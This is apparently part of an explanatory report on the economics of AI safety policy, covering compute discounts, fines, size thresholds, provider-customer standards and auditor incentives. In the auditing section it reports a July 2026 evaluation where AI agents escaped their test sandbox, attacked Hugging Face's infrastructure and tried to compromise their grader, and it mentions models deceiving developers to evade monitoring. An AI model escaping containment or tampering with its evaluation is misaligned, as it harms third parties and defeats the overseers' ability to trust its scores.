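The other three claims concern discounts for a single firm. A large enough discount pushes the chance of disaster toward zero, as long as firms lose something in a disaster. The favoured firm's rivals can no longer compete, so it can spend less on staying ahead and use its cheap compute for safety. But unless *θ* is low, a smaller discount can increase the danger, because it leaves the rivals in the race and gives the favoured firm more compute to race with. A funder who can afford only a small discount therefore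 can't assume that it will make disaster less likely.

This claim also depends on the prize being fixed. If the favoured firm expected to sell a stronger model at a higher price, for example, it would keep improving performance even without a serious rival.

When one firm is more productive at improving performance than the other and the funder can afford only a limited discount, the better firm to subsidise depends on how much safety conflicts with performance. In the paper's example, one firm is twice as productive as its rival and the discount halves the price of compute. If safety becomes much harder as performance rises, it is safer to subsidise the more productive firm, because a wider lead lets it slow down and be careful. Subsidising the weaker firm would bring the two closer together and intensify the race. If safety and performance hardly conflict, both firms are willing to invest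 in safety, and the main danger is that the weaker one skimps on it to keep up. In that case, it is better to subsidise the weaker firm if any firm can cause a disaster.

These comparisons assume that the funder will subsidise at least one firm. At the highest values of *θ* in the paper's illustration, giving no discount is safest.

The last claim is about two firms that are equally productive at safety work, one of which is more worried because it believes safety is harder to achieve. If only the winner can cause a disaster and the difference in beliefs is large enough, it is safer to subsidise the more worried firm, because a firm that thinks safety is trivially easy will spend the money it saves on speed. If the difference is small, subsidising the less worried firm can be safer. If any firm can cause a disaster, subsidising the more worried firm isn't guaranteed to be safer, even when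 the difference is large.

Subsidising a cautious firm can backfire because of how its rival responds. An appendix to the paper considers firms that expect to lose different amounts in a disaster. When the cautious firm gets cheaper compute, the reckless one falls behind and cuts corners to catch up, and the cautious firm may be unable to offset the added danger. When the reckless firm gets the discount instead, it has a lead and less need to hurry, while the cautious firm resists cutting corners. In one of the paper's examples, the cautious firm expects to lose twice as much as its rival, and subsidising the rival is safer at every value of *θ* shown. If safety work is ten times as productive and performance work half as productive, subsidising the cautious firm becomes safer when *θ* is high.

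### How reliable the model is

Jensen and his co-authors couldn't solve the model with algebra, so they solved it numerically. Their program starts with a guess at each firm's spending, finds each firm's best response to the other, and repeats this until the choices stop changing. The result is a Nash equilibrium. To test a claim, they chose many combinations of parameters and checked that it held for each. They describe the claims as robust observations about the model and acknowledge that a finite number of tests is not a mathematical proof. A counterexample could lie between the combinations they tried.

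The model also leaves out several things that matter for setting rates:

- **Entry and exit:** The number of firms is fixed, so the model can't show a discount attracting new competitors or driving a rival out of business.
- **Hidden information:** Whoever sets the prices knows each firm's productivity and beliefs. The paper leaves the case where firms can conceal these to later work.
- **Conditions:** Firms can spend discounted compute on speed as easily as on safety. The paper suggests studying contracts in which a firm commits to a level of safety in return for the discount.
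- **Time:** Firms choose once, so they can't respond as a rival pulls ahead.

The results are more pessimistic about safety payments than they need to be because the discount is unconditional, so it fails the payment-difference test from the third section. If a firm lost the discount when it cut corners, it would have a direct reason to be careful, whatever it believed about the danger.

The model also counts only disasters, so it leaves out the concentration of power that a very large subsidy would create. A single firm would control the most capable AI and face no serious competitor. Whether a lower risk of disaster justifies that is a political question, and critics already object to much weaker measures on these grounds. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, published in October 2026, argues that slowing frontier AI development would give existing companies a virtual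 monopoly over something they consider immensely dangerous.

### Costs the regulator can't see

A regulator can read a firm's revenue from its accounts, but it can't easily see what the firm gives up by being safe. Much of that cost comes from lost customers and slower research, for which there are no invoices. If a subsidy covered whatever costs a firm reported, A in the example above could report a fixed cost of 9 instead of 6 and collect 3 more than its true cost.

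The incentive can reverse when the regulator sets a fine just above a firm's gain from cutting corners. Suppose A convinces the regulator that its gain is only 17, so the regulator sets a flat fine of 18. A can then cut corners, pay the fine and earn 72, compared with 70 under a fine of 21. The same firm may therefore overstate the cost of safety to one agency and understate it to another.

A Pigouvian tax gives firms no reason to exaggerate their costs, because it depends on the harm they cause, but the regulator then has to estimate that harm. Another option is to base each firm's subsidy on what its rivals spend. A firm would then gain nothing directly by exaggerating its own costs. But there are only a handful of frontier labs, so they could agree to exaggerate together.

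### A menu of contracts

A government can also learn about costs by offering a choice of contracts, designed so each kind of firm prefers a different one. Suppose it wants to buy safety testing from a lab. A full programme is worth 22 to the public and a basic one is worth 12. A low-cost lab, which already has good testing tools, can do the full programme for 10 or the basic one for 4. For a high-cost lab, the full programme costs 18 and the basic one costs 6. The government thinks the two types are equally likely but can't tell which type the lab is.

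If the buyer could see each lab's costs, it would buy the full programme from a low-cost lab, for a net benefit of 12, and the basic programme from a high-cost lab, for a net benefit of 6, giving an average of 9. But if it asked labs their type and reimbursed the costs they claimed, a low-cost lab would claim to be high-cost, be paid 6 for the basic programme and keep 2 as profit.

The government can get most of that benefit by offering labs a choice of 12 for the full programme or 6 for the basic one. A low-cost lab earns 2 from either, so a slightly higher payment for the full programme makes it choose that one. A high-cost lab breaks even on the basic programme and would lose 6 on the full one. The government can therefore tell a lab's type from its choice. In the table, an indifferent lab chooses the option the government prefers.

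| Offer | Low-cost lab | High-cost lab | Average net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 for the full programme | Full | Full | 4 |
| 10 for the full programme | Full | Declines | 6 |
| 6 for the basic programme | Basic | Basic | 6 |
| 12 for full or 6 for basic | Full | Basic | 8 |

The 2 that a low-cost lab keeps is called an information rent, a profit it earns only because the government can't see its costs. The rent equals the difference between what the basic programme would cost a high-cost lab and what it would cost a low-cost one, so a less generous basic offer would reduce it. If more than three-quarters of labs were low-cost, the government would do better to drop the basic offer, pay 10 for the full programme and let high-cost labs decline.

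This is a standard problem in the economics of regulation. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) cites Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole's work on how such rents distort outcomes when firms know more than their regulator. Here, high-cost labs would do no testing, although the public would gain 6 from each one that did.

Dropping the basic offer is riskier when labs are racing. A high-cost lab that declines may spend less on safety and take customers from the labs that accepted, and the regulator would then have to pay those labs more. Each lab's cost of taking part therefore depends on who else takes part, so a regulator designing a menu for several rivals must calculate that cost assuming the others accept.

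The government also has to stick to its terms. A lab that chooses the full programme reveals that its costs are low, so next year the government could offer it only 10. If the lab expects this, it does better to choose the basic programme and keep earning 2 every year. A law that fixed the menu for several years would prevent this, but the payments could become outdated as testing tools improved.

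### The charge that safety rules entrench large firms

A common objection to safety rules is that their fixed costs protect large firms from competition. *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds* (Appenzeller and Perault, 2025) argues that start-ups would have to divert money from their products to compliance, leaving a more concentrated market. The article appeared on the website of a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in start-ups. The American Conservative adds that a slower race would let the leading labs cut their enormous spending without fear of being overtaken.

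In the earlier example of a large firm, A, and a small firm, B, suppose B also has 15 of other costs, such as salaries. B makes a profit of 5 when both firms are unsafe but loses 2 when both are safe, so a fine that makes both safe drives B out of business. If A can then serve B's customers with no added cost except for safety, its revenue rises to 100 and its safety cost to 11. A earns 89, compared with 80 in the unregulated market. If B survives, A earns only 70. A therefore has a commercial reason to support the fine only if it expects the fine to drive B out.

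Research on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, gives the objection some support. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites one study that found the law reduced technology firms' profits by 2.1 percent. Another found that firms stored 26 percent less data, but that their total production costs rose by only 0.1 to 0.6 percent because data is a small part of those costs. The review gives more weight to the finding that the costs fell on small firms and the resulting market concentration benefited large ones, which it considers more robust. It recommends reserving the heaviest duties for the largest firms.

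The GDPR covers millions of ordinary businesses, whereas most proposed AI safety rules cover a few developers with very large budgets. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) disputes the claim that compliance costs put start-ups out of business, and treats it as part of a mistaken belief that countries must sacrifice safety for speed. AI laws are too new to settle whether the claim is true. Tam reports in *United States* that California's law took effect in January 2026, that New York's will follow in January 2027, and that Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. The federal bills had not become law by late November 2026.

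A tax might place a smaller fixed burden on small firms than a new set of rules would. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that nearly all firms already file tax returns, while smaller firms facing an unfamiliar rule must hire consultants or build expertise. This advantage is smaller for a tax meant to improve safety, because the rate would have to depend on how careful the firm was, and assessing that also has a fixed cost.

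### Exempting small firms

The usual answer to the objection that rules entrench large firms is to exempt firms below a threshold. Anthropic (2026) proposed one in its Advanced AI Framework, published in June. Its rules would apply only to developers that use more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOPs, basic arithmetic steps) to train a model and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A start-up with $50 million in revenue and a $200 million research budget would be exempt however much compute it used. Penalties would scale with a firm's worldwide revenue.

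The dispute continued over a draft bill that David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, attributed to Anthropic. In October he wrote that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) then called for federal legislation that included audits, embedded evaluators and limits on the speed of development. Sacks replied on 30 November that a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs would burden smaller developers. Leading models use about 100 times as much compute, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

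Sacks is right that 10²⁵ FLOPs no longer marks the frontier. His objection would be strong against a bill that relied on compute alone, but it is much weaker against Anthropic's June proposal, which covers a developer only if it also meets one of the two financial tests. More firms will meet those tests as the industry grows, though. Anthropic suggests that a government agency review the criteria at least once a year.

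Every measure of size has a weakness. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Institute for Law & AI, 2024) supports compute thresholds because they spare small companies and academics, but only as a first filter, since better algorithms can produce dangerous models with less compute. Appenzeller and Perault object that measures based on development can also cover start-ups, and that training costs are hard to assign when one developer builds on another's model. They estimate that the final training run of one DeepSeek model, built on Meta's Llama, cost less than $1,000. Counting all the related research at both companies would bring the figure close to $1 billion. Whether a $100 million cost threshold covers the model therefore depends on which costs the regulator counts.

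Appenzeller and Perault prefer thresholds based on revenue, which is easier to measure and shows whether a firm can afford to comply. But revenue is a poor measure of danger. A well-funded lab could build a very capable system before selling anything, which is presumably why Anthropic's proposal includes research spending as an alternative. One Texas proposal they discuss would have set the threshold at $100 billion in revenue, which could exempt specialist labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic that build some of the most capable models.

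An exemption can also increase harm by helping the exempt firm take business from its competitors. Suppose unsafe AI causes outsiders 0.3 of harm for each unit of the firm's revenue. If B's revenue stayed at its usual 20, exempting it would make sense, because the harm would be 6 and making B safe would cost 7. But if A has to be safe and B doesn't, B takes 10 of revenue from A, and the harm rises to 9. That is more than the exemption saves the firms, which is 7 for B and 0.5 for A. The case for exempting B is weaker still if the danger comes from what its model can do, because one model could cause a disaster however few customers B had.

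Thresholds also discourage firms just below the line from growing. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) makes the general point that most risks vary continuously while thresholds set sharp boundaries. In the example, if firms with revenue below 40 were exempt, crossing the line would cost a firm 8. Its revenue would have to exceed 48.4 before it earned as much as it did just below the line. Some firms would stay small or split in two.

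California's SB 53 requires all developers of frontier models to publish a transparency report for each model, and it places further duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). A California Assembly analysis shows that legislators first added a $100 million revenue threshold to avoid overburdening start-ups. A later Assembly analysis shows that they raised it to $500 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits, both in response to the bill's opponents. The higher threshold helped mid-sized firms, but dropping the audits also relieved the largest firms, which could most easily have paid for them.

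SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. That is less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a firm above the $500 million line. A penalty this small would not deter a firm from skipping the three-month test in the second section's example, where it could gain $100 million or more by doing so.

### Paying the fixed cost

Instead of exempting a small firm, the government can pay the part of its safety cost that doesn't depend on size. The table compares the two approaches for A and B, again leaving aside their other costs.

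| Policy | Who is safe | A earns | B earns | Public cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | Neither | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| Fine of 21 for both | Both | 70 | 13 | 0 |
| Fine of 21, B exempt | A only | 60.5 | 30 | 0 |
| Fine of 21, B's fixed cost paid | Both | 70 | 19 | 6 |

Paying B's fixed cost lowers its safety spending from 35 to 5 percent of its revenue and leaves it almost as well off as before the rule. If B's other costs were 15, it would still make a profit of 4, so A could no longer hope that the rule would drive B out of business. A may even prefer this policy to the exemption, under which A loses customers to a less careful competitor.

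Like any payment for safety, the support must depend on B doing the safety work. Free access to a testing service meets this condition, since a firm that doesn't test gets no benefit from it. SB 53 takes a step in this direction by setting up a consortium to create CalCompute, a public computing cluster for AI research and safety testing. Anthropic's framework similarly suggests government or pooled industry funding for independent evaluators.

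If the government paid both firms' fixed costs, its bill would double to 12, and safety would cost each firm 5 percent of revenue. The largest gain from cutting corners would fall from 20 to 14, so a flat fine slightly above 14 would be enough. But half of the money would go to A, which could already afford to comply. A government could limit this by withdrawing the support gradually as firms grow. In the earlier example with a threshold at 40, paying the full fixed cost of a firm that had just crossed the threshold would reduce the jump in its costs from 8 to 2.

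## Deciding whether to pay or charge the model provider or its customers

The earlier sections deal with competing firms, but the safety of an AI product often depends on firms that trade with one another. A provider trains a general model, and its customers, which are other firms, build products on it and add their own safeguards. In Tsoy's example, a travel agency's reputation suffers when its chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The provider could have made this mistake less likely by doing more safety training, and the agency could have done so by training the model further on its own data.

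A designer can pay or charge the model provider or its customers, but how much each does for safety depends on what it expects the other to do. A provider may do less if the law requires its customers to make up the difference, and customers may do less if someone pays the provider to do more. Two theoretical models of this free-riding differ on whether it makes products less safe.

### How a weak standard can lower safety

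In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) model one provider and one customer that share a product's revenue. The provider invests first, then the customer adds to the provider's work. If either firm withdraws, both earn nothing. A regulator can set a minimum level of safety for the provider's model, the finished product, or both.

In the simplest version, the firms invest only in safety. Suppose each point of safety in the finished product brings in 1 of revenue, which the firms split equally, and a firm that adds *x* points pays *x*²/100. If the provider adds *P* points and the product ends up with *S*, the firms earn

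- provider: *S*/2 − *P*²/100
- customer: *S*/2 − (*S* − *P*)²/100

With no standard, each firm adds 25 points, because another point would cost it more than the half unit of revenue it would receive. The product then has 50 points of safety, and each firm earns 18.75. The customer adds 25 points no matter how many the provider has added.

Suppose the regulator requires finished products to have at least 40 points. The product already has 50, but the rule makes it less safe because the provider can now gain by not investing. If the provider adds nothing, the customer has to add all 40 points to sell the product. That costs the customer 16 of its 20 in revenue, so it still makes a small profit and stays in the market. The provider loses 5 in revenue but saves 6.25 in costs, so it stops investing, and safety falls from 50 to 40. Without the rule, the customer would have added only 25 points,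 and the provider would have lost more revenue than it saved.

Any standard between 37.5 and 50 has this effect in the example. Below 37.5, the provider would lose more revenue than it saved. The range is wider when the provider gets more of the revenue. It is about 30 to 50 if the provider keeps 80 percent, and 45 to 50 if it keeps 20 percent. Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this form, some weak standard on the customer backfires whenever the two firms share revenue.

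### When a stronger standard raises it

A standard for the finished product can't backfire if it is above the level firms would reach without it. The table applies several standards to the same example.

| Minimum standard | Provider adds | Customer adds | Total safety | Provider earns | Customer earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 25 | 50 | 18.75 | 18.75 |
| 40 for the product | 0 | 40 | 40 | 20 | 4 |
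| 100 for the product | 29 | 71 | 100 | 41 | 0 |
| 50 for the provider | 50 | 25 | 75 | 12.5 | 31.25 |
| 50 for the provider, 100 for the product | 50 | 50 | 100 | 25 | 25 |

When the regulator sets a safety standard of 100 points for the product alone, the provider does just enough to keep the customer from leaving, and takes all the profit. If the standard were above 200 points, the firms would abandon the product. A standard for the provider alone raises safety but leaves the provider worse off.

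Both firms are better off under the rule in the last row than without any rule. Each firm pays the whole cost of its own safety work but gets only half of the revenue it brings in, so both invest too little. Both would gain if each kept a promise to add 50 points, but the customer would break its promise once the provider had added its points. The provider expects this, so it doesn't add them. Laufer and colleagues compare this to a prisoner's dilemma and suggest it is one reason firms sometimes ask for regulation.

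In a later version of the paper, Laufer and colleagues let the firms invest in performance as well as safety. Weak standards still backfire whenever both firms would invest in safety and performance without regulation. Firms would do this only if work on one doesn't make work on the other much more expensive. Laufer and colleagues also checked whether the firms could avoid the problem by negotiating how to split the revenue. Across 49,686 simulated games and three ways of choosing the split, some standards still backfired.

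### When customers make up the difference

Tsoy's model has one provider and at least two competing customers. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety. Each customer then negotiates a fee for using the model, decides how much safety work to add, and competes for sales. If an accident happens, only the customers lose reputation or pay fines.

Safety work in this model means collecting training examples. If the provider collects *n* examples and a customer adds *k*, the customer's cost per unit of output is

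*a* + *b* / (*k* + *n*ᵖ)ᵝ.

Here, *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model and *b* is the penalty for imperfect training. The exponent *β* measures how quickly more examples reduce that penalty. The exponent *p*, which is between 0 and 1, accounts for the provider's general examples being less suited to each customer's product than the customer's own examples.

Each extra example helps less than the one before, so every customer has a target number of examples, beyond which another would cost more than it saves. The customer adds enough to bring the provider's total up to that target, so each extra example from the provider means one fewer from the customer. The product gets no safer unless the provider exceeds the target by itself.

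Customers set this target higher than would be best for their joint profit. A customer with fewer accidents has lower costs and sells more, partly by taking sales from rivals, whose losses it ignores. Customers take sales from rivals by being safer because they pay for their own accidents, whereas a firm in the two-firm example from the earlier sections does so by cutting corners.

The effect can be large. Let *m* be the number of customers and *γ* the similarity of their products, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). A small reduction in one customer's costs is worth

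(2 + *γ*(*m* − 2)) / (2 − *γ*)

times as much to that customer as to the whole industry. With five customers and *γ* at 0.5, the ratio is 2.33, and if *β* is 1, each customer's target is 53 percent above the level that maximises joint profit. That doesn't mean they do too much for everyone else. Once consumers' gains from cheaper products are included, five such customers invest slightly too little, and there must be at least eight before they invest too much. Even this comparison leaves out the harm that accidents do to consumers.

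### Why the provider may do too little

The provider's work helps every customer, but the provider gets only part of the benefit through its fees. Suppose five customers each have a target of 100 examples. A customer's own examples cost 16 each, while the provider's cost 1 each. If the provider makes n examples, they replace √n of each customer's own, so 400 replace 20. The provider negotiates fees equal to half of what its work saves the customers.

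| Provider collects | Each customer adds | Customers' total saving | Provider's half | Provider's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 80 | 1,600 | 800 | 400 |
| 1,600 | 60 | 3,200 | 1,600 | 1,600 |

The provider chooses 400 examples, which earns it 400, whereas 1,600 examples would earn it nothing. The firms together would be 400 better off with 1,600 examples. The customers would gain by jointly paying the provider to do more, but each negotiates separately, after the provider has invested. The finished products reach the same level of safety either way, so the provider's underinvestment here wastes money without making anyone less safe.

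This affects which policies work. The results below apply Tsoy's formulas to the example, with *β* at 1.

- **Standard for finished products:** A minimum of 90 examples changes nothing, because customers already reach 100. A minimum of 120 makes each customer add 20 more, and the provider doesn't cut back.
- **Standard for the provider:** Requiring 1,600 examples raises the firms' combined profit by 400 but leaves safety at 100. The provider loses 400 and the customers gain 800.
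- **Subsidy to the provider:** Paying half of its costs also leads it to collect 1,600 examples. The government spends 800 and gets no extra safety, because customers cut their own work.
- **Subsidy to customers:** Paying a quarter of their costs raises their target to about 115, so products become safer. The provider cuts its own collection from 400 to 225, because its work now saves customers less. The government spends about 2,000.

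The answer reverses if the provider alone already exceeds its customers' safety target, which is more likely when it has many customers. Customers then add no safety of their own, so a small subsidy to them has no effect, while a subsidy to the provider makes every product safer.

Fines for accidents also raise safety, but they reduce profits, as do strict standards. If a rule is too strict, customers may stop using the model or the provider may leave the market. Moving part of the customers' existing liability to the provider changes neither safety nor anyone's profit, because the provider raises its fees to match. This result assumes that the provider and each customer negotiate the customer's safety work and the fee together.

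Tsoy's model covers ordinary errors, such as toxic replies and unqualified advice, but explicitly excludes catastrophes. It also assumes that customers are identical, enforcement is perfect, and the AI model doesn't lower costs enough to drive any firm out of business.

### Why the models disagree about backfiring

Tsoy attributes the disagreement mainly to the earlier model's quadratic costs and simpler treatment of bargaining, and less to its lack of competition among customers.

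Under the costs that Laufer and colleagues assume, a customer adds the same amount of safety however much the provider has added. If the provider cuts back, the product becomes less safe unless a standard forces the customer to make up the difference. In Tsoy's model, customers make up the difference even without a standard, so a standard below the safety level they aim for gives the provider no new way to save money.

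The timing of the bargaining determines who bears the cost when the provider cuts back on safety work. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the firms fix their revenue shares before either invests, so the provider can leave the expensive work to the customer and still collect its share. In Tsoy's model, they negotiate afterwards, so a provider that has done little safety work has a less valuable AI model to offer and gets a lower fee.

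Changing the timing alone stops the standard in the first example from backfiring. Suppose the provider invests first, and the firms then agree on a fixed fee that gives the provider half of what the customer will earn after paying for its own safety work. Without a standard, the provider adds 25 points and the customer adds 50, totaling 75. If the regulator required 70 points and the provider stopped investing, the provider's profit would fall from 18.75 to 10.5, so it would keep investing.

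Competition seems less important because, although it raises the customers' target, a single customer with Tsoy's costs would also fill the gap. Laufer and colleagues leave competition among customers to future work. Neither paper tests its assumptions against data from AI firms.

### Choosing whom to pay or charge

Both models imply that a standard for finished products is useless if it is below their present level of safety, and Laufer and colleagues' model implies that it can do harm. A regulator that can't measure the present level well could guard against this harm by also requiring the provider to keep doing the safety work it already does. In the first example, a minimum of 25 points for the provider prevents the harm. A minimum of 10 would not, because the provider would still cut back to 10 under a product standard of 45.

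For subsidies, the designer needs to know whether customers respond to the provider's effort. Laufer and colleagues don't analyse subsidies, but their formulas imply that paying half of either firm's costs would raise total safety from 50 to 75 without reducing the other firm's effort. In Tsoy's model, the same payment can be wasted if it goes to the wrong firm. The designer can check how customers responded when a provider released a noticeably safer model. If they cut their own testing, a payment to the provider would mostly save the customers money.

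The designer should also look at how the provider charges for its model. A fixed share of revenue gives the provider more opportunity to free-ride than a fee that falls when the model is less safe. But a fee can reflect safety only if customers can judge the model's safety before they sign, and they often can't.

A provider can also respond to a subsidy for its customers by raising its price. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, study a subsidy for each use of a model in a market where a rival provider will arrive later. Without the subsidy, the first provider may charge a low fee so that its customer gains experience with the model and stays when the rival arrives. A small subsidy can make a high fee more profitable. The provider then raises its fee by more than the subsidy and shares less of the information needed to adapt the model, and the customer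 invests less in adapting it. In other cases, the subsidy benefits the customer, both providers and consumers. Xu and colleagues study adaptation in general, not safety, but a customer adding safeguards needs much of the same information. Subsidizing the safety work itself instead of use of the model would give the provider less reason to raise its price.

Finally, the choice depends on which firm could prevent the harm. A travel agency can test its chatbot for bad legal advice, but it can't stop a model from breaking into other companies' servers while the provider is still testing the model. Customers' efforts can't replace the provider's for dangers like that, so the payment or penalty has to apply to the provider.

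## Auditing safety so that payments can depend on it

Most of the payments and penalties in the earlier sections depend on whether a firm was safe, which someone has to check. If an auditor misses most corner-cutting or often accuses careful firms, a fine that would be large enough with accurate audits may not change how firms behave.

### Fines when auditors make mistakes

In the two-firm example, a firm gains at most 20 by cutting corners. If an auditor catches 25 percent of the firms that do so, a fine of *F* costs an unsafe firm 0.25*F* on average, so *F* must exceed 80 to outweigh that gain. If the auditor caught every unsafe firm, a fine just above 20 would be enough.

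Auditors also make the opposite mistake. Suppose safe firms have a 5 percent chance of a wrongful fine. Being safe then costs a firm 0.05*F* in expected fines, so a firm that stops cutting corners saves only 0.20*F*, and the fine must exceed 100. In general, if *G* is the gain from cutting corners, *d* the chance of fining an unsafe firm and *f* the chance of fining a safe one, the fine works only when

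*F* > *G* / (*d* − *f*).

| Chance of fining an unsafe firm | Chance of fining a safe firm | Fine must exceed | Safe firm's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0% | 80 | 0 |
| 25% | 5% | 100 | 5 |
| 25% | 15% | 200 | 30 |
| 50% | 5% | 44 | 2.2 |
| 90% | 5% | 24 | 1.2 |

A fine's incentive depends on the gap between the chance of catching an unsafe firm and the chance of wrongly fining a safe one, so a stricter auditor isn't always better. If stricter rules raised detection from 25 to 40 percent but wrongful fines from 5 to 25 percent, the gap would shrink from 20 points to 15, and the fine would have to rise from 100 to 133 to keep the same incentive. If the auditor accused safe and unsafe firms equally often, no fine of any size would give firms a reason to invest in safety.

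A firm's ability to pay sets another limit. If neither firm could pay more than 60, the gap would have to exceed a third. The designer would have to improve the audit, because raising the fine above 60 would achieve nothing.

### Bonuses for passing a test

The same errors weaken a bonus. If a safe firm passes a test 95 percent of the time and an unsafe one passes 75 percent of the time, being safe raises a firm's chance of winning the bonus by 20 percentage points, so the bonus must exceed 100 too. But the funder would then expect to pay about 95 to each safe firm, or 190 in total, compared with 42 if the test were perfect. With a bonus of 90, both firms cutting corners would still be an equilibrium, and the two unsafe firms would collect an average of 135 in total.

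Retakes can make the test nearly useless. If a firm may take it three times and submit any pass, and the results are independent, an unsafe firm passes 98.4 percent of the time and a safe one almost always does, so the bonus would have to exceed about 1,290. If the firm must instead pass two independent tests, a safe firm succeeds 90 percent of the time and an unsafe one 56 percent, so a bonus of 59 is enough. A bonus contract should therefore count every attempt, and someone other than the firm should choose the test.

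### What an auditor can measure

An auditor can look at a firm's spending, procedures, test results or incidents. Spending leaves the best records but is a poor guide to safety, because a firm can relabel other work as safety work or overpay a friendly supplier for an easy test. An auditor might notice that the firm pays far more per test than its rivals, or that its safety budget has grown while the number of faults it finds and fixes has not.

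Checking procedures means asking whether the firm ran the required tests and who approved the release. A firm can go through all the steps without letting them affect its decisions, or adopt rules that are easy to follow. Two warning signs are a review process that has never delayed a release and a firm that loosens its rules just before a launch. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed in July 2026, would make such loosening easier to spot by requiring large developers, from 2028, to publish any material change to their safety framework within 30 days and justify it.

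Test results give more information about the model itself, but a firm can train the model on the test questions or submit a more cautious version than the one it sells. An auditor can check for both by testing the released version on new questions and treating a much lower score as suspicious.

A model can also interfere with a test even if its developer doesn't intend it to. The law firm Holland & Knight describes a July 2026 evaluation in which about 1,200 AI agents, most of them running an unreleased OpenAI model, escaped their isolated test environment. Hundreds attacked the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to compromise the system grading them. If a payment had depended on the score, successful tampering could have earned the developer that payment.

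Incidents are the most direct evidence of harm, but the worst ones are too rare to base payments on. Suppose a firm gains 20 by cutting corners, which raises its chance of a serious incident from 1 to 2 percent a year. A fine charged only after an incident would have to exceed 2,000 to outweigh that gain, because cutting corners makes the firm only one percentage point more likely to pay it.

Smaller incidents happen more often, but the firm usually learns of them first. If it pays a fine for each one it reports, it has a reason not to look for them. It is better to fine the firm for failing to report, and to treat incidents that outsiders discover first as a sign of weak monitoring.

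Under the Illinois Act, theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) or loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around monitoring can count even if nobody is hurt, but only if it greatly raises the risk of catastrophe and wasn't a response to a test designed to provoke such behaviour. A developer might therefore conclude that it needn't report a break-in like the one in July.

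Using two measures is better than using one, as long as the same trick doesn't defeat both. For example, a funder could require a good test result and an invoice from an independent tester, then repeat a few tests on the released model.

### Paying auditors to be vigilant

An auditor that depends on the firm it audits for income has a reason to be lenient. If it earns $5 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the contract for six more years, a bad report could cost it $30 million. A flat fee from the government would remove that pressure, but the auditor would earn the same whether or not it investigated thoroughly.

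In *Both eyes open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) ask how a government could reward private auditors for working harder. They start from Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield's proposal for regulatory markets, in which the government sets safety targets and AI companies must hire a licensed private regulator to check that they meet the targets.

In the model, an auditor first decides whether to be thorough or cheap. A thorough auditor pays 1 unit more and has a 60 percent chance of catching an unsafe company, while a cheap one catches nobody. Two companies then see which kind of auditor they have and run the repeated race from the second section. The auditor slows any company it catches to half the speed of a safe one.

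The government can't see how thorough an auditor is, so it has to base payment on results. It could pay a bounty when an auditor catches unsafe behaviour. Or it could pay every auditor and take the money back from any that missed an unsafe company, which Bova and colleagues call a vigilant incentive. The table applies their formulas to a payment of 1.2.

| How companies behave | Bounty, thorough auditor | Bounty, cheap auditor | Vigilant incentive, thorough auditor | Vigilant incentive, cheap auditor |
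|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the auditor is thorough | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

A bounty for catching companies that cut corners can work if they do so no matter how thorough the auditor is. A thorough auditor then catches enough of them to cover its costs once the bounty exceeds 1.67. But if companies behave well whenever the auditor is thorough, it catches nobody and earns nothing, however large the bounty is. Auditors therefore stop investing in thorough audits, and companies go back to cutting corners. Bounties also tempt auditors to exaggerate what they find, which would mean more wrongful fines.

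The vigilant incentive pays the auditor for deterring companies as well as for catching them. In the last row, a thorough auditor keeps its payment because the companies are safe, and a cheap one loses it because they aren't. If *p* is the chance that a cheap auditor catches an unsafe company, and being thorough costs 1, the payment must exceed

1 / (1 − *p*²).

The value is 1 when a cheap auditor catches nobody and 1.33 when it catches half. The formula squares the catch rate because the auditor must catch both companies to keep the money.

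The scheme can still fail in the other two rows. If companies are always safe, a cheap auditor earns more than a thorough one, so auditors become less thorough and some companies become unsafe again. If companies are unsafe whatever the auditor does, the payment would have to exceed 2.78 to make thorough auditing worthwhile. In the simulations, vigilant incentives make thorough auditors common but not universal.

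Bova and colleagues see an advantage in auditors giving up where they can't deter anyone. A government inspector with the same detection rate would deter more corner-cutting, but would also over-regulate low-risk races. Bova and colleagues accept that over-regulation stops being an important concern if the harm to outsiders is large enough. Companies may also ignore auditors because the prize is huge, and outsiders could need protection most in those races.

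The government also needs its own way of finding what auditors miss. The model assumes it always finds these misses. If it found them only a quarter of the time, a cheap auditor facing the companies in the last row would keep its payment three times out of four. The payment would then have to exceed 4 instead of 1. The model also leaves out collusion between auditors and companies. Its simulations have 50 of each, but there are only a few frontier labs, so an auditor would find it harder to replace a client it had offended.

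### Certification with a subsidy or a penalty

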